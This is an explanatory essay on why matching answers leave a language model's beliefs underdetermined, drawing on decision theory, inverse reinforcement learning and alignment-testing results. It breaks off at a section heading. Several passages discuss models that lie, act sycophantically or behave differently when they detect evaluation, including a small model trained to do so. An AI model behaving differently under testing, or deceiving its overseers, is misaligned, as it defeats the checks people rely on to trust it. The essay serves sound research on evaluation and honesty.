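# Why behavioral agreement underdetermines what a language model believes

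## How a language model answers, and what it would be for it to believe the answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. When a user asks a model whether whales are mammals, it answers yes without qualification, as a person would. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it is ever correct to say that a model believes such an answer, though it is natural to say so. Part of the difficulty is that a model's answers may fit several different accounts of what it believes, even if it gives the same answer under every wording of a question or matches a truthful person on every item of a test. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well.

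### From text to the next token

The core of the program is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network computes. The network works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The three mid-sized models in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) have lists of roughly 128,000 to 150,000 tokens.

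Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, trace how a language model processes the prompt "New Orleans is in". The network turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "Orleans" reflect the "New" before it. A small network then reworks each token's numbers separately. From the last token's numbers at the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for each new token of the reply.

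Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular text. They hold what the model has computed about that text, and they change with every word of it. The weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next and hold what the model has retained from its training, such as what it has retained about New Orleans.

### What training rewards

Developers set the weights in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they feed the network the opening of a passage and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. The models in *Structure Over Scale* were pre-trained on about 15 to 36 trillion tokens. Pre-training doesn't reward truth as such, so the network learns to predict a falsehood that many people write down just as it learns to predict a fact.

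Even so, prediction at this level is hard without keeping track of facts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue it correctly. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model can only predict tokens because pre-training rewarded only that. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with evolution. Natural selection favored reproductive success, yet it produced animals that track the truth in some domains. The argument shows only that a model could track the truth, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does.

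Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may continue with four more, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into something that behaves like an assistant, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the subject, describes the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good sample responses. Preference tuning rewards the answers people chose when comparing two from the model; often a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model when a program confirms its result, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests.

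In each case the reward can favor a false answer. People may prefer a wrong answer that pleases them, and an answer key may contain a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that most of the tests developers use to compare models penalize uncertainty. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model shaped by these tests will tend to answer firmly whether or not it has grounds for its answer.

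### Prompts and personas

A prompt is the text a model receives before it produces its own. It changes the model's activations but not its weights, and so changes the probabilities of the text that follows. Chatbot developers use this by formatting a conversation as a script with two roles, the user and the Assistant, and having the model write the Assistant's lines.

The Assistant is a persona, the character a model speaks as. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compare the model to an author who can write many characters. One of their base models continued a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm one. To write that, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't suspect, but this is no reason to think the model itself wants the job. They think post-training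 mostly refines one such character, the Assistant, and that it is sensible to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals even where it is doubtful to speak of the network's. They leave open whether the network also has aims of its own. A belief could therefore belong to the Assistant or to the network, and the phrase "the model believes" doesn't specify which.

### Output, information, belief and value

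Outputs, stored information, beliefs, and values are easy to confuse. An output is the text a model produces. Stored information is whatever someone with the right tools could recover from the model's weights or activations. A belief is a state that tracks how things are and guides what its owner says and does. A value, or desire, is a state that favors some outcomes over others and steers its owner toward the favored ones.

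An encyclopedia contains the information that whales are mammals but has no beliefs. Millière and Buckner give an example of a similar gap in language models, between containing information and using it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are". Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read from the model's activations that the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not rely on it, since activations can carry information that never affects the output. To test whether the model relies on it, researchers have to remove the information and see whether the verb goes wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein set further conditions for a belief: the state should be accurate where one would expect it to be, cohere with related states, take the same form across topics, and help produce the output.

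Beliefs and values together produce behavior, so it is hard to infer one from behavior without knowing the other. A man who walks into the rain without an umbrella may think it is dry outside, or may not mind getting wet. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that having more true beliefs helps both a truth-teller and a deceiver, even though they say opposite things.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is confident but not certain. Millière and Buckner report an objection from the philosophers Keeling and Street to treating the probabilities a language model computes as its credences. The model's probabilities attach to tokens, while a credence attaches to a claim about the world. A model might assign a probability of 0.98 to the token "True" because the statement is true, or because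 "True" was the answer to the previous nine questions in the quiz it is continuing.

### Three kinds of agreement

Behavioral agreement means matching outputs, and the term covers three comparisons. A model can agree with itself by giving the same answer to different wordings of a question. It can agree with a standard, usually the truth, and test scores measure this kind of agreement. Two models can also agree with each other.

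None of these guarantees the others. A model with a settled misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. Two models can share the misconception, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when both models in a pair answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one large collection of results and 60 percent in another. These rates were about twice the baselines or more, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models tested scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. Consensus among models is therefore weak evidence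 that an answer is true, and even weaker evidence that any of them has a belief.

### Three answerers and a hundred questions

Suppose three systems answer the same 100 simple true-or-false questions, such as whether whales are mammals, whether Paris is the capital of France, and whether 18 − 12 = 5. The truth-teller gives the true answer. The grade-seeker gives the answer its grader would mark correct. The role-player gives the answer its character would give, and that character is a careful astronomy teacher living in 1995. The grader and the teacher both know all 100 answers, so the three systems give identical answers.

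Two more questions distinguish them. The grader mistakenly believes, as many people do, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, while the teacher knows it isn't. The grader also knows that the International Astronomical Union stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, which the teacher cannot know.

| Statement | Truth-teller | Grade-seeker | Role-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | False | True | False |
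| The International Astronomical Union currently counts Pluto as a planet. | False | False | True |

The statement about the Wall separates the grade-seeker from the truth-teller and the role-player. The statement about Pluto separates the role-player from the other two. No single true-or-false question could separate all three, because it has only two possible answers. To write these two statements, the examiner had to know what the grader gets wrong and when the teacher lived. Without that knowledge, an examiner could add a thousand more easy questions and still be unable to tell the three apart.

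*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a well-known earlier version of this example, in which an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening in the vault. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. In training, where people can see everything that matters, the two give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ when a thief has tampered with the camera in a way no person could detect. Christiano and colleagues add that if the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, which copies the mistake. The grade-seeker would have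 the same advantage if one of the 100 answers in the key were wrong.

Researchers call the range of cases on which they trained or tested a model its distribution. The 100 easy questions are on-distribution for the three answerers. The questions about the Wall and Pluto are off-distribution, and they differ from the earlier cases in exactly the respect that matters. Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, illustrates this with made-up objects called thneebs. All the thneebs in the training pictures are red and have the same shape. A network that has learned the color and one that has learned the shape both score perfectly on those pictures, but they classify a red object of another shape differently. Cotra reports that networks usually learn the color, whereas most people would go by the shape.

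### A measure of separation

Much of the research on belief in models uses scores instead of answers. A probe, for example, gives each statement a number, and researchers check whether true statements get higher numbers than false ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a true statement) scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

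Three true statements might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. If every score s became 1 − s, the AUROC would drop to 1/9, or about 0.11. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the scores separate the two groups well but rank false statements above true ones.

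AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. Classifying statements as true when they score above 0.5 would get four of the six right, and a cut-off of 0.35 would get five right, but the AUROC is the same in both cases. However, AUROC does not show which property the scores track. On the 100 easy questions, a score reaches an AUROC of 1 whether it tracks truth, the grader's marks, or the opinions of a teacher in 1995.

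### Lying, sycophancy and honesty

These distinctions matter because people want to know whether a model is lying to them as well as whether its answers are correct. Whether it is lying depends on what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. Honesty is then whether a model's statements match its beliefs, and accuracy is whether its beliefs are true. Across the 27 models tested, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These results depend on treating a model's belief as the answer it gave consistently when nothing in the prompt pressed it to say otherwise.

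Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a less clear case. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a popular definition on which a sycophantic model favors the user's beliefs over truthful answers. This definition doesn't mention what the model believes. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the model may just be bad at subtraction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts such agreement as sycophancy only if the model answers a neutral prompt correctly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't require a factual error. It looks for the displacement of independent judgment, which assumes that the model had a judgment in the first place.

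Developers' standards for their models also refer to belief. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Performative assertions, such as those in a persuasive essay the user requested, are exempt. By these standards, the role-player's answer about Pluto is not a lie if everyone knows about the role. The grade-seeker's answer about the Wall may be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the system believes about the Wall and what it wants the grader to think.

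According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), all such labels describe behavior usefully only if researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and predict its actions from them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone can yet do this well enough to label particular cases. They worry, among other things, that a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change the model's belief. If a model is told that the year is 1995 and then calls Pluto a planet, it could be lying, playing along, or reporting what it now believes. They argue that distinguishing deception from simpler behavior requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models these claims are hard to establish at best and possibly underdetermined.

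## The argument that matching behavior leaves belief open

The case for underdetermination has four premises. Anyone who studies a system has seen only some of its outputs. More than one combination of beliefs and desires predicts those outputs. These combinations predict different outputs in cases that nobody has observed. Nothing in the observed outputs favors one combination over the others. If all four premises hold, the observed outputs do not determine what the system believes or wants.

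The truth-teller and the grade-seeker satisfy all four. Both give an examiner the same 100 answers, though the truth-teller wants to state the facts and the grade-seeker wants good marks. They would answer differently about the Great Wall, but none of the 100 answers is about it.

### Three strengths

How much the argument shows depends on how much behavior the examiner gets to see.

In the mildest version of the argument, the sample leaves belief open, but more data of the same kind is enough to settle it. Suppose the quiz draws on a bank of 10,000 questions that includes the one about the Wall, and the examiner has asked only 100 of them. If the examiner keeps asking questions from the bank, the one about the Wall will eventually come up.

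In a stronger version of the argument, even all of a system's behavior in one environment leaves its beliefs open. An environment is the fixed circumstances that supply a system's inputs and determine what follows from its actions. If the bank contains only questions that the grader can answer correctly, the examiner can go through all 10,000 and find no difference. To find one, the examiner has to change the environment by writing a new kind of question or bringing in a different grader.

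The strongest version of the argument is that even all possible behavior in every environment would not settle what a system believes. This version doesn't need the premise about unobserved cases, because rival accounts that fit all possible behavior never predict different outputs. They differ only in what they attribute to the system. To choose between them, the examiner needs either an assumption about how beliefs and desires produce behavior, such as that the system is rational, or evidence other than behavior, such as how developers trained the system or what it computes internally. Some philosophers would reply that if two accounts fit all possible behavior equally well, there is no fact about which is right.

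### Trading belief against desire

Behavior depends on beliefs and desires together, so it is easy to find different combinations of the two that produce the same behavior. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the act a with the highest expected utility, the sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over all possible states s. The term p(s) is the agent's credence in s, and u(a, s) is how much the agent values the result of a in s.

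Suppose a quiz gives one point for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and 0.6 for "I don't know". An answerer says a statement is true. It may say so because it is fairly confident and values points equally whether or not the statement is true, or because it is undecided but cares four times as much about points if the statement is true.

| | Credence in the statement | Value of a point if it is true | Value of a point if it is false | Expected utility of "true" | Of "false" | Of "I don't know" |
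|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answerer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Undecided answerer | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Changing the points won't separate the two answerers. For both, credence times value comes to 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false, so they rank any set of options the same way. More generally, if we replace each p(s) with a different credence q(s) that is above zero wherever p(s) is, and replace u(a, s) with u(a, s) × p(s)/q(s), every product stays the same. Asking the answerers how sure they are doesn't help either, because a reply is another act with its own payoff. Under a scoring rule that makes it best for the confident answerer to report its true credence of 0.8, the undecided one would also report 0.8.

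Values like these are ordinary. A doctor who orders a scan for a rare cancer may think the cancer is likely, or may think it unlikely but care much more about the outcome if the patient has it. Decision theorists call such utilities state-dependent. The classic derivations of a unique credence from a person's choices assume which outcomes the person values equally in every state. According to *Realism and representations in decision theory*, representations that determine the same preferences are not all psychologically equivalent. On that view, the two answerers differ psychologically, even though no choice would reveal the difference.

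### Many rewards for the same conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning observes behavior and tries to work out the reward function that the behavior maximizes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that this problem generally has many solutions, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behavior optimal.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a world of separate states in which each action leads to other states with known probabilities. A policy π specifies an action for every state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem, π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

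(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under the action a, respectively. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, the policy's action leads on average to states at least as good as those any other action would lead to.

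Any reward that passes this test still passes if an observer doubles it or adds the same amount to every state. Neither change affects what the agent prefers. A reward of zero everywhere also passes, because an agent that values all states equally has no reason to prefer any other policy. But rewards that differ in substance often pass too. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows.

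Moving the walls resolves this. In one altered maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transitions freely can determine the reward as closely as desired, apart from its units and a constant. This takes only a small number of environments, which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. By contrast, in simulated 10 × 10 mazes with a top reward of 10, the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 at its worst square. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021)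 prove that if an agent randomizes its choices to a set degree, its behavior under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent's actions affect the world, and that the agent knows it too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt that instead assumes the observer knows the agent's goal. If the agent does well at that goal under a wide range of interventions, its choices reveal its causal model of the world. Suppose a hidden trait determines which of two treatments works. The experimenter gradually raises the share of patients who have the trait and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must expect equal benefit from both, which gives the experimenter an equation for the agent's beliefs about the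 treatments. The theorem does not establish whether anything inside the agent represents this model. Each method recovers either the beliefs or the goal by taking the other as known, and Levine notes that recovering both from behavior requires further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem remains even when an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. Every planner p has a reversed planner, −p, that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite. The reversed planner with the reversed reward therefore produces the same policy: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, every game a chess champion plays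 is consistent with wanting to win and choosing good moves, but also with wanting to lose and always choosing the move that serves this aim worst. Anyone trying to help the champion would need to know which is true, because helping someone win and helping them lose require opposite actions.

### A known goal and an unknown world model

Suppose, more generously, that an observer knows exactly what a system wants and that it always makes the choice it judges best. Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how well the observer could then predict its decisions in a new environment (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025).

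Bellot and colleagues assume that the system acts as if it had a world model, but they make no claim about its actual machinery. They describe the world model as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its causes, together with probabilities for unobserved background factors. Such a model covers interventions as well as ordinary events. The intervention do(z) sets the variable Z to z and leaves the other rules unchanged. They define a belief as any probability that follows from the system's world model, such as an 80 percent chance that a treatment will work.

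A system is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where P̂ is the system's model, P is the real environment, and V is all the observed variables. The observer knows these probabilities but not the rules that produce them. When the environment changes, the system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better in every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

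Theorem 1 states when an observer can rule out a decision under do(z). Let Y be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be what the system sees before it decides. For a decision d, let w = P_d(c, z) be the share of cases in which the system sees c and Z already has the value z. Let v = E_d(Y | c, z) be the average utility in those cases, and let r = 1 − P_d(z) be the share of cases in which Z has some other value. The data allow the expected utility of d to be as low as

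L(d) = vw / (w + r)

and as high as

H(d) = (vw + r) / (w + r).

The system is weakly predictable if and only if L(d) > H(e) for some decisions d and e, in which case it will not choose e.

The data show how decisions turn out in cases where Z already had the value z. They don't show how the remaining cases, the share r, would turn out with Z at z. L(d) is calculated by assuming that those cases would all go as badly as possible, and H(e) by assuming that they would all go as well as possible. An observer can therefore rule out more if the intervention sets Z to a value that was already common.

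In the paper's medical example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients of five equally common types. Neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. Blood pressure is at level 1 in types 1 and 4 and at level 0 in the others. Treatment A works for two of the five types and treatment B for three. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at level 1. Two world models make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different predictions about these patients.

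| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Observed: A works | Observed: B works | Model 1, pressure fixed: A works | Model 1: B works | Model 2, pressure fixed: A works | Model 2: B works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
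| Success rate | | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

An AI with model 1 would give these patients treatment B, and an AI with model 2 would give them treatment A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, because the second drug changes nothing for them, but disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen at level 1. Watching the AI treat another million patients without the second drug would not reveal which model it has.

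The theorem confirms that no other use of the data would let the observer rule out either treatment. If the AI sees nothing about the patient before it decides, the denominators in L (the minimum) and H (the maximum) equal 1. For treatment A, L is 0.2 and H is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. For treatment B, L is 0.4 and H is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The observer could rule out A only if B's minimum exceeded A's maximum, but it is 0.4 lower. The observer could rule out B only if A's minimum exceeded B's maximum, but it is 0.8 lower. If instead nine patients in ten had usually been at level 1, and B had worked for all of these and A for none, B's minimum would be 0.9 and A's maximum 0.1. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose A.

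Bellot and colleagues also vary the assumptions. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range of models it could have. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, the observer can rule out nothing, however much data there is. The observer can also infer less without knowing the AI's goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90 percent of the official measure's successes as successes. The shortfalls then grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.64 and 0.82. If there is no known link between the AI's idea and the official measure, both shortfalls become 1, the largest possible value, and the data are useless.

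An AI's behavior can leave some of its beliefs open even when its environment doesn't change. By one test, a decision is fair if it would have had the same value had the person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever an AI does in its familiar environment, it may believe that its decisions pass this test exactly. An observer could never conclude from such behavior that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it believes its decisions are even close to fair. Behavior puts tighter limits on beliefs about harm. In the medical example, without the second drug, the AI must believe that at most two fifths of patients would recover on A but not on B.

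These results are strong because the assumptions favor the observer. Under grounding, the observer already knows the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment, which an observer of a real system would have to establish. A single world model and a single utility also may not fit a chatbot, which may speak as different characters under different prompts. But people use chatbots in many different circumstances, and evidence from varied circumstances narrows the range of models.

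### Tests of alignment

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the argument to alignment tests, which developers use to check whether a model acts on the values they intend. Two hypotheses about a model's values are normatively indistinguishable under a test if they assign the same probability to every possible result.

The main theorem assumes that the test covers a finite set of interactions, that a model may respond to clues that it is being tested, and that there are two hypotheses on which the model behaves identically in the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the test cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. The proof uses the fact that the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and of the model's replies. The replies have the same probabilities on both hypotheses, so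 the transcripts do too.

The assumption that two such hypotheses exist already contains most of this conclusion. The proof doesn't need the assumption about clues, since the truth-teller and the grade-seeker satisfy the theorem even though neither can tell whether it is being tested. The theorem gives no reason to think that the rival hypothesis is plausible for a real model. Santos-Grueiro offers some evidence by training a small language model to follow one policy when its prompt explicitly indicates evaluation and another when it indicates deployment. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

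Another result in the paper, which depends less on its definitions, limits how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and use. The difference, measured as the largest gap in the probability of any set of actions, is at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the model's input carries about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2, and if the input carries no such information, there is no gap. This gives developers a reason to make tests resemble real use. But the input includes the questions themselves, so if users ask about topics that the test left out, the topic alone may distinguish use from testing, and the limit becomes looser.

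### Whether simplicity or prior knowledge can decide

Matching answers don't help an examiner choose between accounts of a system that predict the same answers. The examiner can still reasonably prefer the simplest account or the one that prior knowledge makes most likely, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. Suppose an examiner thinks before the quiz that a system is nine times as likely to be a truth-teller as a grade-seeker. Both would certainly give the 100 answers that the examiner then sees, so by Bayes' theorem the odds after the quiz are still nine to one. The examiner is right to favor the truth-teller only if there was a good reason for the original odds.

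Simplicity is a poor reason to prefer one account over another in at least one setting. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. They find three absurd accounts of any agent that are about as simple as an account can be. In the first, the agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In the second, it wants to perform exactly the actions it performs. In the third, it wants to avoid exactly those actions and always does the opposite of what it wants. A program for any of these needs little more than a description of the behavior. A sensible account of a person must also describe the person's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible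 accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, though their arguments for this are informal and program length depends on the programming language. Their point about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more characters of code, so simplicity is hardly a reason to prefer the account in which the champion wants to win over the one in which the champion wants to lose.

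Santos-Grueiro argues that the appeal to simplicity fails in practice too, because about 1,500 training examples were enough to make the small model behave differently under evaluation. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the examples explicitly taught the model to do so. A preference for simplicity in training might still keep a model from learning such a policy when the examples don't teach it.

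Knowing how a system developed is more useful than a general preference for simpler explanations. If the answer key contained a mistake and training rewarded the system for repeating it, the examiner should think it more likely that the system is a grade-seeker. If networks usually sort unfamiliar objects by color where people would sort them by shape, the examiner shouldn't assume that a network has learned what a person would have. Researchers can check such claims by training many systems and seeing what they learn. Even so, Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that somebody has to assume something about what counts as roughly rational behavior, or about which goals are likely, because observations of behavior can't provide that assumption.

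### The same doubt about other people

The argument may seem to prove too much, because it applies to people as well. We see only a sample of anyone's behavior, and different combinations of beliefs and desires fit that sample. Yet nobody seriously doubts that other people believe, for example, that whales are mammals.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply their theorem mainly to people. Yet people constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses of reason, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Shared assumptions can still be false, and people don't share all their assumptions. In one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior.

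Shared biology offers a reason to trust some of these assumptions. Each person knows, only from their own case, that saying whales are mammals can go with believing it. A neighbor has the same kind of brain, with the same evolutionary history, and probably learned about whales in much the same way, so it is reasonable to expect similar causes behind similar answers. The same reasoning makes it very unlikely that a chess champion is trying to lose and failing every time, because people do not generally work like that.

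Little of this carries over to a language model. It has no brain or evolutionary history, and it learned about whales by predicting text. Its answers resemble a person's because developers trained it to imitate what people write and then rewarded it for answers people liked. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the answers have similar causes. An observer who treats a model's answers like a neighbor's assumes that they do, but biology supports that assumption only for the neighbor.

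Biology supports the general view that people have beliefs and act on them in familiar ways, but it rarely shows what a particular person believes. A student who rejects the theory of evolution can get a perfect score on a biology exam by giving the textbook's answers. The student's brain is like anyone else's, yet the examiner cannot tell from the exam alone that the student doesn't believe those answers. To find out, the examiner would have to hear what the student says among friends, or see what the student does when something other than a grade is at stake. A language model raises the further question of whether it has beliefs at all.

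Biology is also not the only possible basis for comparison. Predicting what people write may have given a model internal states that function in some ways like beliefs, and experiments can test for them. Some of these experiments would be impossible with the student. Researchers can copy a model, ask each copy the same question in different circumstances, and read or change the activations that lead to each answer.

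## Models that pass the same tests and differ elsewhere

The truth-teller and the grade-seeker are invented, but researchers have trained real networks that match on one set of questions and still differ. Some give different answers to new kinds of questions, while others give the same answers but compute them differently. A difference in answers is usually better evidence of a difference in belief than a difference in computation is, since two people can reach the same belief by different routes.

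### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's activations into an answer. Both are random choices determined by a number called the random seed.

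The standard test consisted of new examples from the same source as the training data. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and on average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the examples. All 100 copies answered 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly, and all 100 got another 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a test called HANS, which detects models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. By that rule, "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer". On three types of example where this shortcut fails, guessing would score 50 percent, and the copies scored as follows.

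| Type of example | First sentence | Sentence that does not follow | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

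A copy that scores 0 on the swapped sentences applies the shortcut every time, while one that scores 66 percent must be using word order to some extent, though not reliably. On the standard test, word overlap and grammar presumably give the same answer most of the time, so that test could not distinguish the two ways of judging.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on such examples and the copies that failed them also have weights in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where a model's error stays low.

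If these copies have beliefs about what sentences imply, some of them disagree about the doctor and the lawyer, and the standard test didn't detect the disagreement. But the experiment doesn't establish that they have such beliefs. A copy that scores 40 percent may have no settled view of swapped sentences.

### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in image recognition, medicine and other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new cases similar to those they were trained on.

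They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data contain a misleading clue. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a model trained on the photographs may learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Every copy of the model should then learn the same clue and fail in the same way when the ink is missing, whereas copies should fail in different ways if the training data don't favor one rule over another.

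D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Two copies also disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on 51 percent of photographs that showed such objects in unusual positions and settings.

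In another experiment, they trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies were almost identically calibrated on pictures from the four types of camera used in training, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual rates of disease about equally well. Their calibration differed markedly on pictures from a fifth type of camera. If a model's probabilities express credences, the two copies' credences were about equally reliable for the familiar cameras but not for the new one.

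Ordinary training produced the variation among the BERT copies and the image classifiers, whereas Santos-Grueiro had to train a small model explicitly to behave differently under evaluation.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

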